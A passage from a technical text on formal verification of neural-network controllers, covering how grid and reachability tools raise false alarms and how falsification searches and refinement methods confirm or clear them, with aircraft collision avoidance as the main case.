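Here $A_c$ is the list of commands possible in the cell, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th outcome of command $a$, and $C_i(a)$ is the set of cells that this outcome could reach. The outer maximum applies the most dangerous command on the list to the whole cell, even if only a small part of the cell receives it. Katz and colleagues call the resulting error policy overapproximation error. The inner maximum treats the whole cell as moving to the most dangerous next cell that any of its states could reach, which introduces what they call worst-case transition error.

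To reduce the first error, they start with one large cell and split any cell that allows several commands, down to a minimum size. This puts small cells along the decision boundaries and leaves large ones elsewhere. To reduce the second error, they split cells while computing the risk, wherever the possible next cells differ too much in risk. The table gives the highest computed risk 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, for an intruder descending at 90 feet per second.

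| Cells that the method splits | Number of cells | Time | Computed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with several possible commands | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also those whose next cells differ in risk by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also those whose commands differ in risk by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

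The controller and the aircraft model are the same in every row, so the whole drop in risk from 1.0 to 0.0268 is overestimation that the cells had added. Most of it came from the transitions. Splitting cells further to make the commands less ambiguous took four times as long and lowered the risk only from 0.0305 to 0.0268, possibly because the grid in the first row already had small cells along the boundaries. Ambiguous commands may matter more on a coarser grid.

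For the full model, with any intruder climb rate in the modelled range, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days of computation. Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of several starting points. The computed risk was never lower than the simulated risk and followed it closely in the cases they plotted, though they expect more computation to lower the bound further.

### Paths that no single trajectory follows

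When a grid method flags a system as possibly unsafe, it can list a chain of cells that leads from the initial set to the unsafe set. If the tool's bounds on the plant and network are exact, some state in each cell of the chain moves to some state in the next. But the state that arrives in a cell may not be the one that moves on to the next cell.

Suppose the distance between two aircraft shrinks by 4 feet per step and the grid cells are 10 feet wide. A distance of 92 feet becomes 88, so the cell $[90,100]$ leads to $[80,90]$. A distance of 82 feet becomes 78, so $[80,90]$ leads to $[70,80]$. On the grid, the distance can therefore shrink by 10 feet per step. If the aircraft start 90 to 100 feet apart and a distance below 60 feet is unsafe, the tool raises a false alarm at step 4, when the true distance is at least 74 feet. With cells 5 feet wide, the distance on the grid shrinks by at most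 5 feet per step, and the tool proves five steps safe.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, by Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), states the general condition for a robot steered by a neural network that reads laser scans. Every step of the real system must have a counterpart in the finite model, a relationship called a simulation relation, but the finite model may also contain steps and paths that the real system lacks. The method works backwards from the obstacles and removes every cell from which some path in the finite model leads to a collision. The remaining starting states are safe, but some of the removed ones may be safe too. The same is true of the pairs in the analysis by Clavière and colleagues, because a path in the analysis can enter a merged box along one trajectory and leave along another.

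Julian and Kochenderfer ran into this problem with HorizontalCAS, a version with five turn commands and 74 million cells. When both aircraft had the same speed, the analysis overestimated how close the intruder could get, to the point of a near collision. They add that the method cannot in general prove safety against an intruder as manoeuvrable as the ownship. Such an intruder could chase the ownship into a near collision, so some of these alarms may be real.

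Measurement errors can also make a path found on the grid possible in a real encounter. With position errors of up to 5 percent of the distance between the aircraft, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, and the analysis found paths on which the controller kept switching between the two until a near collision. If the cells were ambiguous only because of the grid, such a path might not occur in any real encounter. But an error that changes from second to second could make a real controller alternate in the same way.

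Pilot delay caused similar reversals in VerticalCAS. If the pilot may follow any instruction from the last three seconds, an ownship told to descend may climb past the intruder instead. The controller then orders a climb just as the pilot begins the earlier descent. Julian and Kochenderfer prevented this by forbidding a second reversal, and the changed system passed the analysis. When the analysis flagged HorizontalCAS under looser turn rates, they retrained its networks to issue warnings earlier. As with set-based training, these proofs do not show whether the flags on the original controllers were false.

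## Searching a flagged region for a real violation

A single trajectory from the initial set into the unsafe set proves that a flag is real. To find one, we have to search the starting states, but a flag identifies a later time and a region, such as a range of positions and speeds after 3 seconds, where the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set.

Running the system backwards from the overlap is hard because undoing a control step requires the command the plant was carrying out, which the controller computed from the earlier state the analyst is trying to find. Several states can also share a successor. In the loop where the next state is $x+u$ and the two-neuron controller returns $u=-x$, every state moves to 0, so 0 has infinitely many predecessors.

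Most tools therefore simulate forwards from chosen starting states. A flag can still narrow the search if the analyst has split the initial set, because only the pieces whose enclosures touch the unsafe set need simulating.

### Choosing the starting states

The simplest way to search is to sample starting states at random, as CROWN-Reach's falsifier does. Sasaki and colleagues report that random simulation found a violation in all five VerticalCAS cases that the tool did not verify, each in about 0.2 seconds or less. The initial sets in those cases are tiny, spanning 4 feet of altitude at a single climb rate.

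The corners of the box are another natural choice of starting points for simulation. A box with $n$ uncertain variables has $2^n$ corners, so the cruise control benchmark, with four variables, has 16. Its starting margin is smallest when the lead car is as far back as possible and the ego car is as far forward and as fast as possible. If the margin at every later moment also changed in only one direction with each variable, a single simulation from the worst corner would show whether the box contains a real violation. This isn't guaranteed with a neural controller, but simulating from the guessed worst corner often works.

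JuliaReach starts its falsification runs with every variable at its highest initial value. In one benchmark, a double pendulum (two rods joined end to end) has two angles and two angular velocities that all start between 1 and 1.3 and must stay within ±1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Starting from the highest values, JuliaReach found a violation within 18 control steps of 0.02 seconds each, and CROWN-Reach also found one. On an airplane benchmark, starting from the highest values led to a violation within seven control steps of 0.1 seconds each, because the plane drifted too far sideways.

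Simulating only from the corners of a flagged region can also miss a violation. Suppose a closed loop moves each starting state $x$ in $[-1,1]$ to $3-x^2$, and the unsafe set is $x\ge2.9$. Both corners move to 2, which is safe, but every starting state within 0.316 of 0 leads to a violation.

Optimisation can find such states if each run has a score that shows how close it came to danger. The usual score is the robustness of the run, its smallest signed distance to the unsafe set:

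$$\rho(x_0)=\min_{0\le t\le H} d(s(t)).$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, and $d$ is positive outside the unsafe set and negative inside it, so a negative robustness means a violation. In the example, a run from 0.8 has robustness 0.54. If each step of the search moves the starting state downhill by a quarter of the slope of $\rho$, the first step reaches 0.4, with robustness 0.06, and the second reaches 0.2, with robustness −0.06.

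Falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach work this way. The user writes the specification in a temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. The tool simulates some runs, computes their robustness, and uses heuristics such as stochastic global optimisation to choose the next starting states. The search can get stuck at a local minimum where the robustness is low but still positive. If the controller chooses from a short list of commands, the robustness can also jump where the command changes, so the slope on one side of the jump doesn't predict the robustness on the other.

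Goyal and Duggirala (2020) use a target state more directly in *NeuralExplorer*. They define the inverse sensitivity as the change in the starting state that shifts the trajectory by a vector $v$ at time $t$. For a linear closed loop with matrix $A$, it is $e^{-At}v$. For other loops, they train a network to estimate it, typically from 30 or 50 simulated trajectories. The search simulates a run from a random starting state, computes the difference between the target and the state reached at time $t$, moves the starting state by the estimated correction, and repeats. To look for a violation, it uses random states in the unsafe set as targets.

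Two of the test systems had neural controllers: a car in a valley and a quadrotor. After five corrections, the remaining distance to the target was between 2 and 13 percent of the original distance. The learned estimate for the car had a mean relative error of 70 percent, but this did little harm because each correction starts from a fresh simulation. The method needed far fewer runs than S-TaLiRo on some other systems, but S-TaLiRo found a violation sooner on others. Training took 10 minutes for the car and 25 for the quadrotor.

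An analyst could pick targets from the overlap between the computed reachable set and the unsafe set. If the system cannot actually reach a target, no correction to the starting state will produce a run that hits it, and the search will end with a run that only comes close. This suggests that the flagged state is a false alarm but doesn't prove it, because the search may have stopped too early. A correction can also move the starting state outside the initial set, and a run from there would not count as a violation.

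### Simulating first, then enclosing the run

CORA first simulates random runs and rigorously encloses any violating run. It tries to verify the system only if all the runs are clean. In the 2026 competition, this order let CORA falsify the double pendulum in 5.6 seconds and the airplane in 6.8 seconds. Looking for violations first can save a lot of time. JuliaReach, for example, needed 0.4 seconds to falsify one double pendulum controller and 14 minutes to verify another.

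CORA flags a region only after a round of random simulations has failed to find a violation, so any real violation in the flagged region is probably hard to find by chance. A tool that skips this round may also flag regions where random simulations would easily find a violation.

A validated simulation computes a rigorous enclosure of a single run. An ordinary simulator solves the differential equation in small steps and makes a small error at each one, which matters if the run only just enters the unsafe set or if the system amplifies small differences. A validated simulation instead applies reachability analysis with a single point as the initial set. It encloses the rounding and truncation errors and carries them forward like any other uncertainty.

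Starting the analysis from a single point removes most of the looseness, because a very thin input interval rarely contains a ReLU's bend and leaves almost no error in a sigmoid or tanh neuron. Even a crude tool can then validate a short run. In the loop $x'=1.5x+u$ with $u=-x$, interval bounds multiply the half-width by 2.5 at every step. With an initial rounding error of $10^{-12}$, the half-width is still below 0.0001 after 20 steps but reaches about 0.87 after 30, so a crude tool cannot validate long runs.

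The enclosure of a run confirms a violation only if it lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment. If it only overlaps the boundary, the result is another flag, this time for a single run. It helps to continue the search after finding the first run with negative robustness, because a run that goes 0.5 units into the unsafe set can be confirmed with a much wider enclosure than one that goes in by 0.001.

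### Sets that contain only reachable states

A tool can compute an inner approximation, a set containing only reachable states, instead of enclosing a single unsafe trajectory. *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) proposes using inner approximations to decide whether a failed proof is a false alarm. If an inner approximation contains an unsafe state, some trajectory reaches that state and the system is unsafe.

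One of their examples is an inner approximation of the range of $f(x)=x^2-x$ for $x$ between 2 and 3. At the centre, $f(2.5)=3.75$. The slope $2x-1$ lies between 3 and 5, so moving half a unit from the centre changes $f$ by between 1.5 and 2.5. Using the largest change in both directions gives the outer range $[1.25,6.25]$. Using the smallest gives the inner range $[2.25,5.25]$, and $f$ takes every value in it because $f$ is continuous. The true range is $[2,6]$.

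| Unsafe if $f$ is at least | Outer range | Inner range | Conclusion | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | touches | touches | unsafe | unsafe |
| 5.8 | touches | misses | none | unsafe |
| 6.1 | touches | misses | none | safe |
| 6.5 | misses | misses | safe | safe |

Applied to a dynamical system, $f$ becomes the function that maps a starting state to the value of one state variable at time $t$. Let $[a,b]$ enclose that value for the trajectory from the centre of the initial set, and let $r_i$ be the half-width of the $i$-th starting variable. Let $m_i$ and $M_i$ be the smallest and largest magnitudes that the derivative with respect to that variable may have, with $m_i=0$ if the derivative may change sign. Then the true range contains

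$$\Big[\,b-\sum_i m_i r_i,\;\; a+\sum_i m_i r_i\,\Big]$$

and lies within

$$\Big[\,a-\sum_i M_i r_i,\;\; b+\sum_i M_i r_i\,\Big].$$

The interval $[a,b]$ comes from a validated simulation. The derivatives also obey a differential equation, so the tool can enclose them in the same way. If these enclosures are loose, $m_i$ drops towards zero and the lower limit of the inner interval rises above the upper one. The inner approximation is then empty and does not show whether the flagged violation is real.

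Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, apply the method to neural controllers and believe that their tool was the first to compute inner approximations for such systems. One of their test systems has two state variables with

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=u\,x_2^2-x_1,$$

starting with $x_1$ between 0.8 and 0.9 and $x_2$ between 0.5 and 0.6. The controller is a sigmoid network with a control step of 0.2 seconds, and the safety condition is that $x_1$ never exceeds 1. The outer approximation crossed 1 and so raised a flag. The inner approximation also crossed 1, which proved that the violation was real without anyone having to find the starting state.

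The method works less well when the reachable set is thin. In the same system, after 7 seconds the inner range for $x_1$ was about a quarter as wide as the outer range, and the inner range for $x_2$ was empty. With a tanh controller, both inner ranges were empty. Reducing the integration step from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds made the outer range for $x_1$ 82 percent wider, and RINO then found no inner range. Goubault and Putot attribute such losses of precision to the more frequent enclosures that shorter steps require. On a version of cruise control with a smaller initial set, the inner range for the ego car's position was 74 percent as wide as the outer range.

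These ranges each cover a single variable, so they show that some run reaches a given position and some run reaches a given speed, but not that one run reaches both. Inner approximations of several variables together are possible but harder, since the joint set in the example above shrinks almost to a curve. For a condition such as the safe distance in cruise control, applying the formula to the margin is better because the margin is one number. RINO also requires differentiable activation functions, so it does not handle ReLU networks.

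Inner approximations can also be computed backwards from a target. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how to compute a set of states that are all certain to reach a given target. The method starts with a box containing every state that must reach the target, then looks for the largest part of the box whose forward over-approximation lies entirely inside the target. If the target is the unsafe set, any overlap between the result and the initial set would confirm that the flagged violation is real and provide a whole region of starting states that lead to it. Loose over-approximations usually cause false alarms, but here they may hide a real violation and cannot create a false one, because an enclosure that is too large extends outside the unsafe set.

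### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022) carried out an especially thorough search for real violations in ACAS Xu, a drone collision avoidance system with 45 neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, they set out to prove the system safe over its full range of speeds and encounter geometries. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, so neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot could explain a failure. Earlier simulations with uncertain sensing and control had estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but they did not separate the effect of the uncertainty from that of the controller.

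The analysis changes the controller slightly. Before a network runs, the system rounds the relative position, the ownship's heading and both speeds to a grid, so every state in a grid cell receives the same command. The tool finds that command by running the network once. It doesn't need to bound the network or relax any neurons, so the network's size hardly matters.

Because the controller has only five commands, the tool can work backwards by trying each of them:

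1. It divides the collision states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, into pieces along the grid lines, and pairs each piece with a command that may have led to it.
2. It computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under that command. A steady turn rotates the velocity vector, which is a linear operation, so the tool only has to apply the inverse matrix.
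3. It runs the networks on every grid cell that this earlier set touches and keeps only the parts where the controller really would have issued the command.
4. It repeats the process from those parts until nothing remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

If the tool gets back to the start of an encounter, the rounded system has a collision. The tool then picks a point near the middle of the set of starting states it has found and simulates the original controller from there, without rounding. If the original system also collides, the violation is real. Otherwise the tool halves one of the grid spacings and tries again.

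Apart from numerical error, the backward search is exact for the rounded system, but the rounded system doesn't enclose the original one, so this is not reachability analysis by over-approximation. The replay identifies collisions that occur only in the rounded system, but the search can also miss collisions in the original system, and the replay doesn't find those.

Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces to check. The tool usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when they replayed these first cases on the original system. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the ownship starts to turn at once but is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving away from its path, until the controller orders a turn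 that brings it back and causes a collision that would not have happened without the controller.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran restricted its speed to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. With these changes, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. The proof would apply to a system that actually rounded its inputs, under the same assumptions, but it does not cover the original networks.

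The rounded system was unsafe when the ownship flew at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. Replays on the original system ended safely at first, but Bak and Tran refined the grid until one ended in a collision, with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second. A safe replay rules out only one starting state, so if they had treated the alarm as false after the first one, they would have missed a real collision.

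Bak and Tran also tried to prove safety for slow intruders, but found a real collision after 159 seconds with one flying at 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder was passing directly behind the ownship, where the angle the network receives jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. A confirmed violation can show an engineer what to repair, which an enclosure that touches the unsafe set rarely does.

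Bak and Tran compared their method with Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS analysis by running it on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same fixed speeds. It proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two processor-hours, compared with 227 for HorizontalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof is stronger, because their grid covers everything the original networks can do, not just the rounded system. But this coverage also makes the grid much worse at finding real violations, because a chain of cells may not match any trajectory.

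### What a clean search leaves open

Since the original system does collide, Bak and Tran could measure how often random simulation would have found a collision. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in each of two settings, choosing the angles and speeds uniformly from the full operating range. A batch contained 17.07 collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and lost their vertical separation after 25 to 160 seconds.

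If collisions occur independently, the number in a batch follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no collisions is $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the average number per batch. For $\lambda=17.07$ this is about 4 in 100 million, so a single batch would almost certainly contain a collision. For $\lambda=0.07$ it is 0.93, so a single batch of 1.5 million simulations would probably contain none, even though the system is unsafe.

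A search that finds no violation still gives an upper bound on the probability of one. If each run has probability $p$ of ending in a violation, $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so after $n$ clean runs the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is at most about $3/n$. For 1.5 million runs, the bound is 2 in a million. The true rate in the second setting was about 1 in 21 million, well below this bound. The analyst would need about 64 million runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collision.

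The $3/n$ bound also can't rule out a small set of bad starting states, because it only limits the share of sampled encounters that lead to danger. A flag means that at least one starting state might. If a violation requires each of six variables to be in the top tenth of its range, only one uniform sample in a million will land there on average, and 100,000 runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

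The collision at 964.1 feet per second lies in a speed band where no random run collided. In each setting, uniform sampling places about 4.5 percent of the 150 million runs, or some 6.8 million, in the band from 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The fastest ownship in any random collision flew at 452.3 feet per second in level encounters and 343.0 in the others. From these runs, an analyst might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that a flag on the band was false.

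Optimisation makes a search more likely to find a violation, but the statistical bound no longer applies. The $3/n$ rule assumes that the runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas an optimiser chooses each starting state based on earlier runs. If S-TaLiRo finds no violation, the analyst therefore still needs a separate random sample to bound the share of bad starting states.

It is still unknown whether the spacecraft docking benchmark has a real violation, since simulations have found none but no tool has verified the full initial set.

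### Violations that belong to a different system

A simulated violation confirms a flag only if the simulation and the flag concern the same system. In the 2026 competition, immrax falsified the single pendulum under continuous feedback, while the other three tools verified it with a sampled controller. The pendulum's angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and must be between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds onwards. Under continuous feedback, the run from the upper corner of the initial set enters that range too late, but with the sampled controller every run enters it in time. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

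Whether a loop violates its specification can depend on whether the controller acts continuously or at sampled times. Let $\dot x=u$ and $u=-2x$, starting from $x=1$. With continuous feedback, the state after half a second is $e^{-1}=0.368$. If the controller updates every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between updates, each step multiplies the state by 0.9, and after ten steps it is $0.9^{10}=0.349$. The sampled state is smaller because each held command was computed when the state was further from zero, so it pushes slightly harder. If the state had to be below 0.36 by then, the sampled loop would pass and the continuous one would fail. With $u=-50x$ the outcome is reversed, because the continuous loop settles quickly but each sampled step multiplies the state by −1.5, so the sampled loop diverges.

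Something similar may have happened with the pendulum, although Sasaki and colleagues do not analyse the cause. They name attitude control, a benchmark about steering a rigid body's orientation, as another case where continuous feedback may change the verdict. However, they report immrax's result on this benchmark inconsistently, listing it as falsified in the results table but as verified in the text. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the sampled version.

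The assumptions about the pilot matter in the same way. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the aircraft must avoid a near collision for every acceleration the pilot may choose within the permitted range. Some tools cannot handle all these choices, so the competition allows them to assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system under the middle acceleration and falsified it under the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The violation also counts against the full benchmark, because the pilot is allowed to choose that acceleration, but the proof covers only a pilot who always picks the middle one.

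Even the second assumption may not be the worst case. Each acceleration also affects which instruction the controller gives next, so a pilot who first moves away from the intruder might end up in a worse position later. A proof under this assumption therefore doesn't cover every pilot.

Timing can also hide a violation. Bak and Tran checked for collisions once a second, when the controller runs. Two aircraft that approach head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, have a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second. They cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. A collision found at a check is also real in continuous time, but a replay that shows no collision may have missed one between checks.

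## Clearing a flag by tightening the analysis

To prove that a flag is false, the analyst has to compute a smaller enclosure that still contains every reachable state but does not intersect the unsafe set. Safe simulations are not enough. The plant, the controller and the initial set stay the same, so the proof applies to the flagged system.

### Splitting the initial set

The simplest way to tighten an enclosure is to cut the initial set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds on the network and the plant. The pieces cover the whole initial set, so if every piece is safe, the system is safe.

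Everett and colleagues tested splitting the initial set on a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration the network sets. The mass had to avoid an unsafe set and be almost at rest near the origin after five steps. Their fast method, based on linear programming, could not prove this from the whole initial set but could when the set was split into 16 pieces. They measured looseness as the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one. Splitting reduced looseness from 848 to 19.9 and raised the computing time from 0.63 to 9.87 seconds. The slower semidefinite method, which uses a better relaxation, had a looseness of 206 on the whole set. With the same 16 pieces its looseness was 19.4, almost the same as the fast method's, but it took 347 seconds.

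The amount of computation depends on how many variables the tool has to split. Cutting each of $d$ variables into $k$ parts gives $k^d$ pieces. Only variables with uncertain starting values need splitting, which is six of the 12 state variables in the quadrotor benchmark.

Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach's 1,024 pieces for that benchmark came from cutting each of the three position coordinates into eight parts and one velocity into two, leaving the other two velocities whole. The proof took 3,466 seconds. Cutting each of the six variables into eight parts would give 262,144 pieces and take about ten days at the same rate.

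Analysing a set in fewer pieces doesn't necessarily take less time. On the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took 825 seconds. CROWN-Reach analyses pieces in parallel, which explains part of the difference. It cut the two angles most finely, into five parts each, while JuliaReach cut one of the angular velocities most finely, into six. The best way to split a set therefore depends on the tool as well as the system.

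Parallel hardware reduces the time per piece but not the number of pieces needed. Shen and Chou run their tool, DiffReach, on a graphics processor. In one test, splitting into eight pieces reduced the volume of the enclosure from 91.9 to 27.6, while the time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gain was smaller on a ten-joint robot arm whose joint velocities were all uncertain. With 512 pieces, the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip shrank from 0.84 to 0.74, while the range in 100,000 simulated runs was 0.48. Even halving the range of each joint velocity would take 1,024 pieces.

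### Splitting only where it helps

In guided splitting, the tool analyses the whole set first, discards every piece it can prove safe, and cuts only the pieces that still cause the flag.

Suppose that four variables are uncertain and that a tool splits a piece of the initial set by halving the range of all four, which gives 16 smaller pieces. Three rounds of splitting every piece produce 4,096 pieces. A guided tool splits only the pieces that fail. If only the piece at one corner fails each time, it analyses $1+16+16+16=49$ pieces. If every piece along one face of the box fails, it analyses 1,169. Guidance helps most when the starting states that come close to danger lie in a small part of the initial set.

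The position of a cut can matter more than the number of pieces. In the earlier loop $x'=1.5x+u$ with the two-neuron controller $u=-x$, the initial set is $[-0.1,0.1]$ and the unsafe set is $|x|\ge1$. With lower slope 0, the enclosure of the whole set raises a false alarm at step 6. Cutting the set into three equal parts delays the alarm only to step 9, and 101 equal parts delay it to step 18, because the middle part always contains 0, where both neurons bend. A single cut at 0 removes the alarm at every step, because the bounds on each half are exact. In larger networks, the bends form slanted surfaces through the state space, and no single cut along one variable removes them all.

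Published results give little evidence of how much guided splitting helps with closed loops. CORA used recursive splitting to verify the standard navigation controller, and CROWN-Reach used a fixed grid, but the tools differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the splitting strategy. Rober and How note that guided strategies can take many iterations to settle, and they chose the grid for their own experiments by trial and error.

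### Aiming the bounds at the flagged condition

A tool can clear a flag by tightening the bounds on the condition that raised it, without shrinking the input set. Suppose the unsafe set consists of all states $x$ with $c\cdot x\ge d$, where $c$ is a list of weights. The tool then only needs an upper bound on $c\cdot x$ that is below $d$, so it can let the enclosure grow in other directions.

As with the two-neuron controller, the best slope for a ReLU's lower line depends on the quantity being bounded. Let $x$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and suppose the flagged quantity is

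$$q=0.3x-\max(0,x).$$

Let $q=0.3x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x\in[-1,1]$, and suppose values of 0.2 or more are unsafe. The true maximum of $q$ is 0, so no unsafe value is reachable. Replacing the ReLU by a lower line $\alpha x$, with $0\le\alpha\le 1$, gives $q\le(0.3-\alpha)x$, which is at most $|0.3-\alpha|$. Slope 0 therefore gives a bound of 0.3 and a false alarm. Changing the slope to 0.3 lowers the bound to the true maximum of 0, which clears the flag.

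If the specification applies the same limit to $0.8x-\max(0,x)$, the best slope for that condition is 0.8. The best single slope for both conditions is 0.55, which gives a bound of 0.25 for each and clears neither flag. Optimising the slope separately for each condition clears both flags but takes an extra computation.

In a query over several steps, the tool can calculate how the final bound changes with the slope of every neuron in every copy of the network, and adjust all the slopes together. It can stop as soon as the bound falls below $d$. CROWN-Reach can optimise slopes with α-CROWN, but Sasaki and colleagues do not report how much optimising slopes and splitting each contribute to its success.

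Shen and Chou made their whole reachability computation differentiable, so that an optimiser can shrink the reachable set. In the test where eight pieces gave a volume of 27.6, 20 gradient steps gave 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds instead of 4.8. The optimiser targets the set's size, so it may shrink the set in directions irrelevant to the flag. When their robot planner uses gradient steps, it also changes the planned actions, so a smaller set doesn't show whether a flag on the old plan was false.

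### Recomputing only the sets that raise a flag

Since a loose enclosure does no harm until it touches the unsafe set, Rober and How built an algorithm, Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification (CARV), that uses cheap one-step sets by default and multi-step queries only where one of those sets raises a flag. The user sets a limit $k_{\max}$ on how many steps a single query may cover. At each time step $t$, the algorithm

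1. computes the next set from the previous one with a one-step calculation, and moves on if the result misses the unsafe set;
2. otherwise looks back up to $k_{\max}$ steps for sets that it has already refined, and recomputes the flagged set directly from each of them, starting with the most recent, until one result misses the unsafe set;
3. if this fails, goes back to the initial set in jumps of $k_{\max}$ steps, then recomputes the sets at those points in order, each directly from the one before, until it reaches step $t$ again;
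4. reports that it could not verify the system if the flagged set still touches the unsafe set.

For example, if the limit is 10 steps and a flag appears at step 35, the last resort is to recompute the sets at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35. Every new set is an over-approximation, so the proof is sound. The later one-step sets also become tighter because they start from a tighter set.

Rober and How first tested CARV on a double integrator over 30 steps, with limits on position and velocity. The one-step set at step 5 violated a limit, and CARV cleared this flag by recomputing the set directly from the initial set. They approximated the true behaviour with simulated samples. Samples can miss reachable states, so the gap between the samples and the enclosure may overstate how loose the enclosure is. The safety proof does not depend on the samples.

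Rober and How's harder test was a ground robot that moves 0.2 units per step over 52 steps, with two obstacles. They also enlarged both obstacles to see how small a margin each method could handle.

| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot | Largest added radius with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | proved in 20.8 s | proved in 540 s | 0.11 |
| Pure multi-step queries | proved in 29.4 s | out of memory after 40 steps | not tested |
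| Fixed alternation | not proved, 1.8 s | not proved, 9.7 s | below 0.002 |
| CARV | proved in 3.1 s | proved in 9.3 s | 0.20 with a limit of 10, 0.29 with a limit of 24 |

Splitting the ground robot's initial set took $6\times6\times18=648$ pieces and 33,696 one-step calculations, and filled all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. CARV needed only one-step sets until about step 35, when one of them touched the second obstacle.

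The fixed alternation ran a multi-step query every ten steps, and two sets near the end touched an obstacle. CARV proved the robot safe, so both flags were false. Running the multi-step query every eight steps also proved the robot safe, but none of the other intervals that Rober and How tried between 6 and 24 worked. The eight-step schedule failed too once they added 0.002 to the radii of the obstacles. CARV succeeded with every limit of 8 or more. With limits of 6 and 7 it failed, and it took longer than usual because it tried every available refinement before stopping.

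Every method in the table encloses the robot's position in boxes. Rober and How calculate that a single box per step cannot prove the robot safe once the added radius exceeds 0.33. Above that radius, even the tightest box around the reachable set would touch an obstacle, although the robot might still miss it. Better bounds on the network would not clear such a flag, which would require a different shape or splitting.

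### Working from both ends

An enclosure that starts from the initial set is usually loosest at the end of the horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* replaces the last few forward steps with an analysis that runs backwards from the unsafe set. To prove that a discrete-time system is safe for $T=F+B$ steps, the method

1. computes forward enclosures for the first $F$ steps and checks that none touches the unsafe set;
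2. computes enclosures of all states that could enter the unsafe set within the next $B$ steps;
3. checks that the forward enclosure at step $F$ misses all of these backward enclosures.

A trajectory that became unsafe after step $F$ would be in both the forward enclosure and one of the backward enclosures at step $F$. If the forward enclosure overlaps none of the backward enclosures, no such trajectory exists. The backward enclosures are also larger than the true sets they enclose, so an overlap can be a false alarm.

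In the backward computation, the tool has to bound the network over every state from which the system might reach the unsafe set. Those states aren't known in advance, so the tool starts with the system's whole operating region, which gives very loose bounds. It then repeats the calculation over the resulting box until the box shrinks by less than about 1 percent or the tool has made ten attempts. On attitude control, the repetition made the backward enclosure about 200 times smaller, and about 3,000 times smaller than the one from an earlier tool.

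The experiments used controllers of three sizes for each of three systems adapted from the competition, and the ranges in the table cover those sizes. Forward analysis checks safety and arrival at the goal in one run, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Steps forward and backward | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, safety only | FABRIC, safety and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
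| TORA | 15 and 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 17–26 s |
| Unicycle, a simple car | 47 and 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 521–793 s |
| Attitude control | 8 and 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 10,808–14,841 s |

When checking safety alone, FABRIC was four to seven times as fast as forward analysis on the car and about 1.7 times as fast on attitude control. On TORA it took about three times as long, because the backward steps took longer than the forward steps they replaced. The reported experiments include no case where forward analysis raised a flag and FABRIC cleared it, so they don't show directly whether FABRIC can resolve false alarms that forward analysis cannot.

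### When refinement cannot finish

Refinement clears a false alarm once the surplus is smaller than the margin, which is the smallest distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set. Suppose the tool cuts the initial set into pieces of width $w$, and the surplus is at most $Cw^p$ for some constants $C$ and $p$. To clear a flag with margin $m$, the tool needs pieces no wider than

$$w=\left(\frac mC\right)^{1/p}.$$

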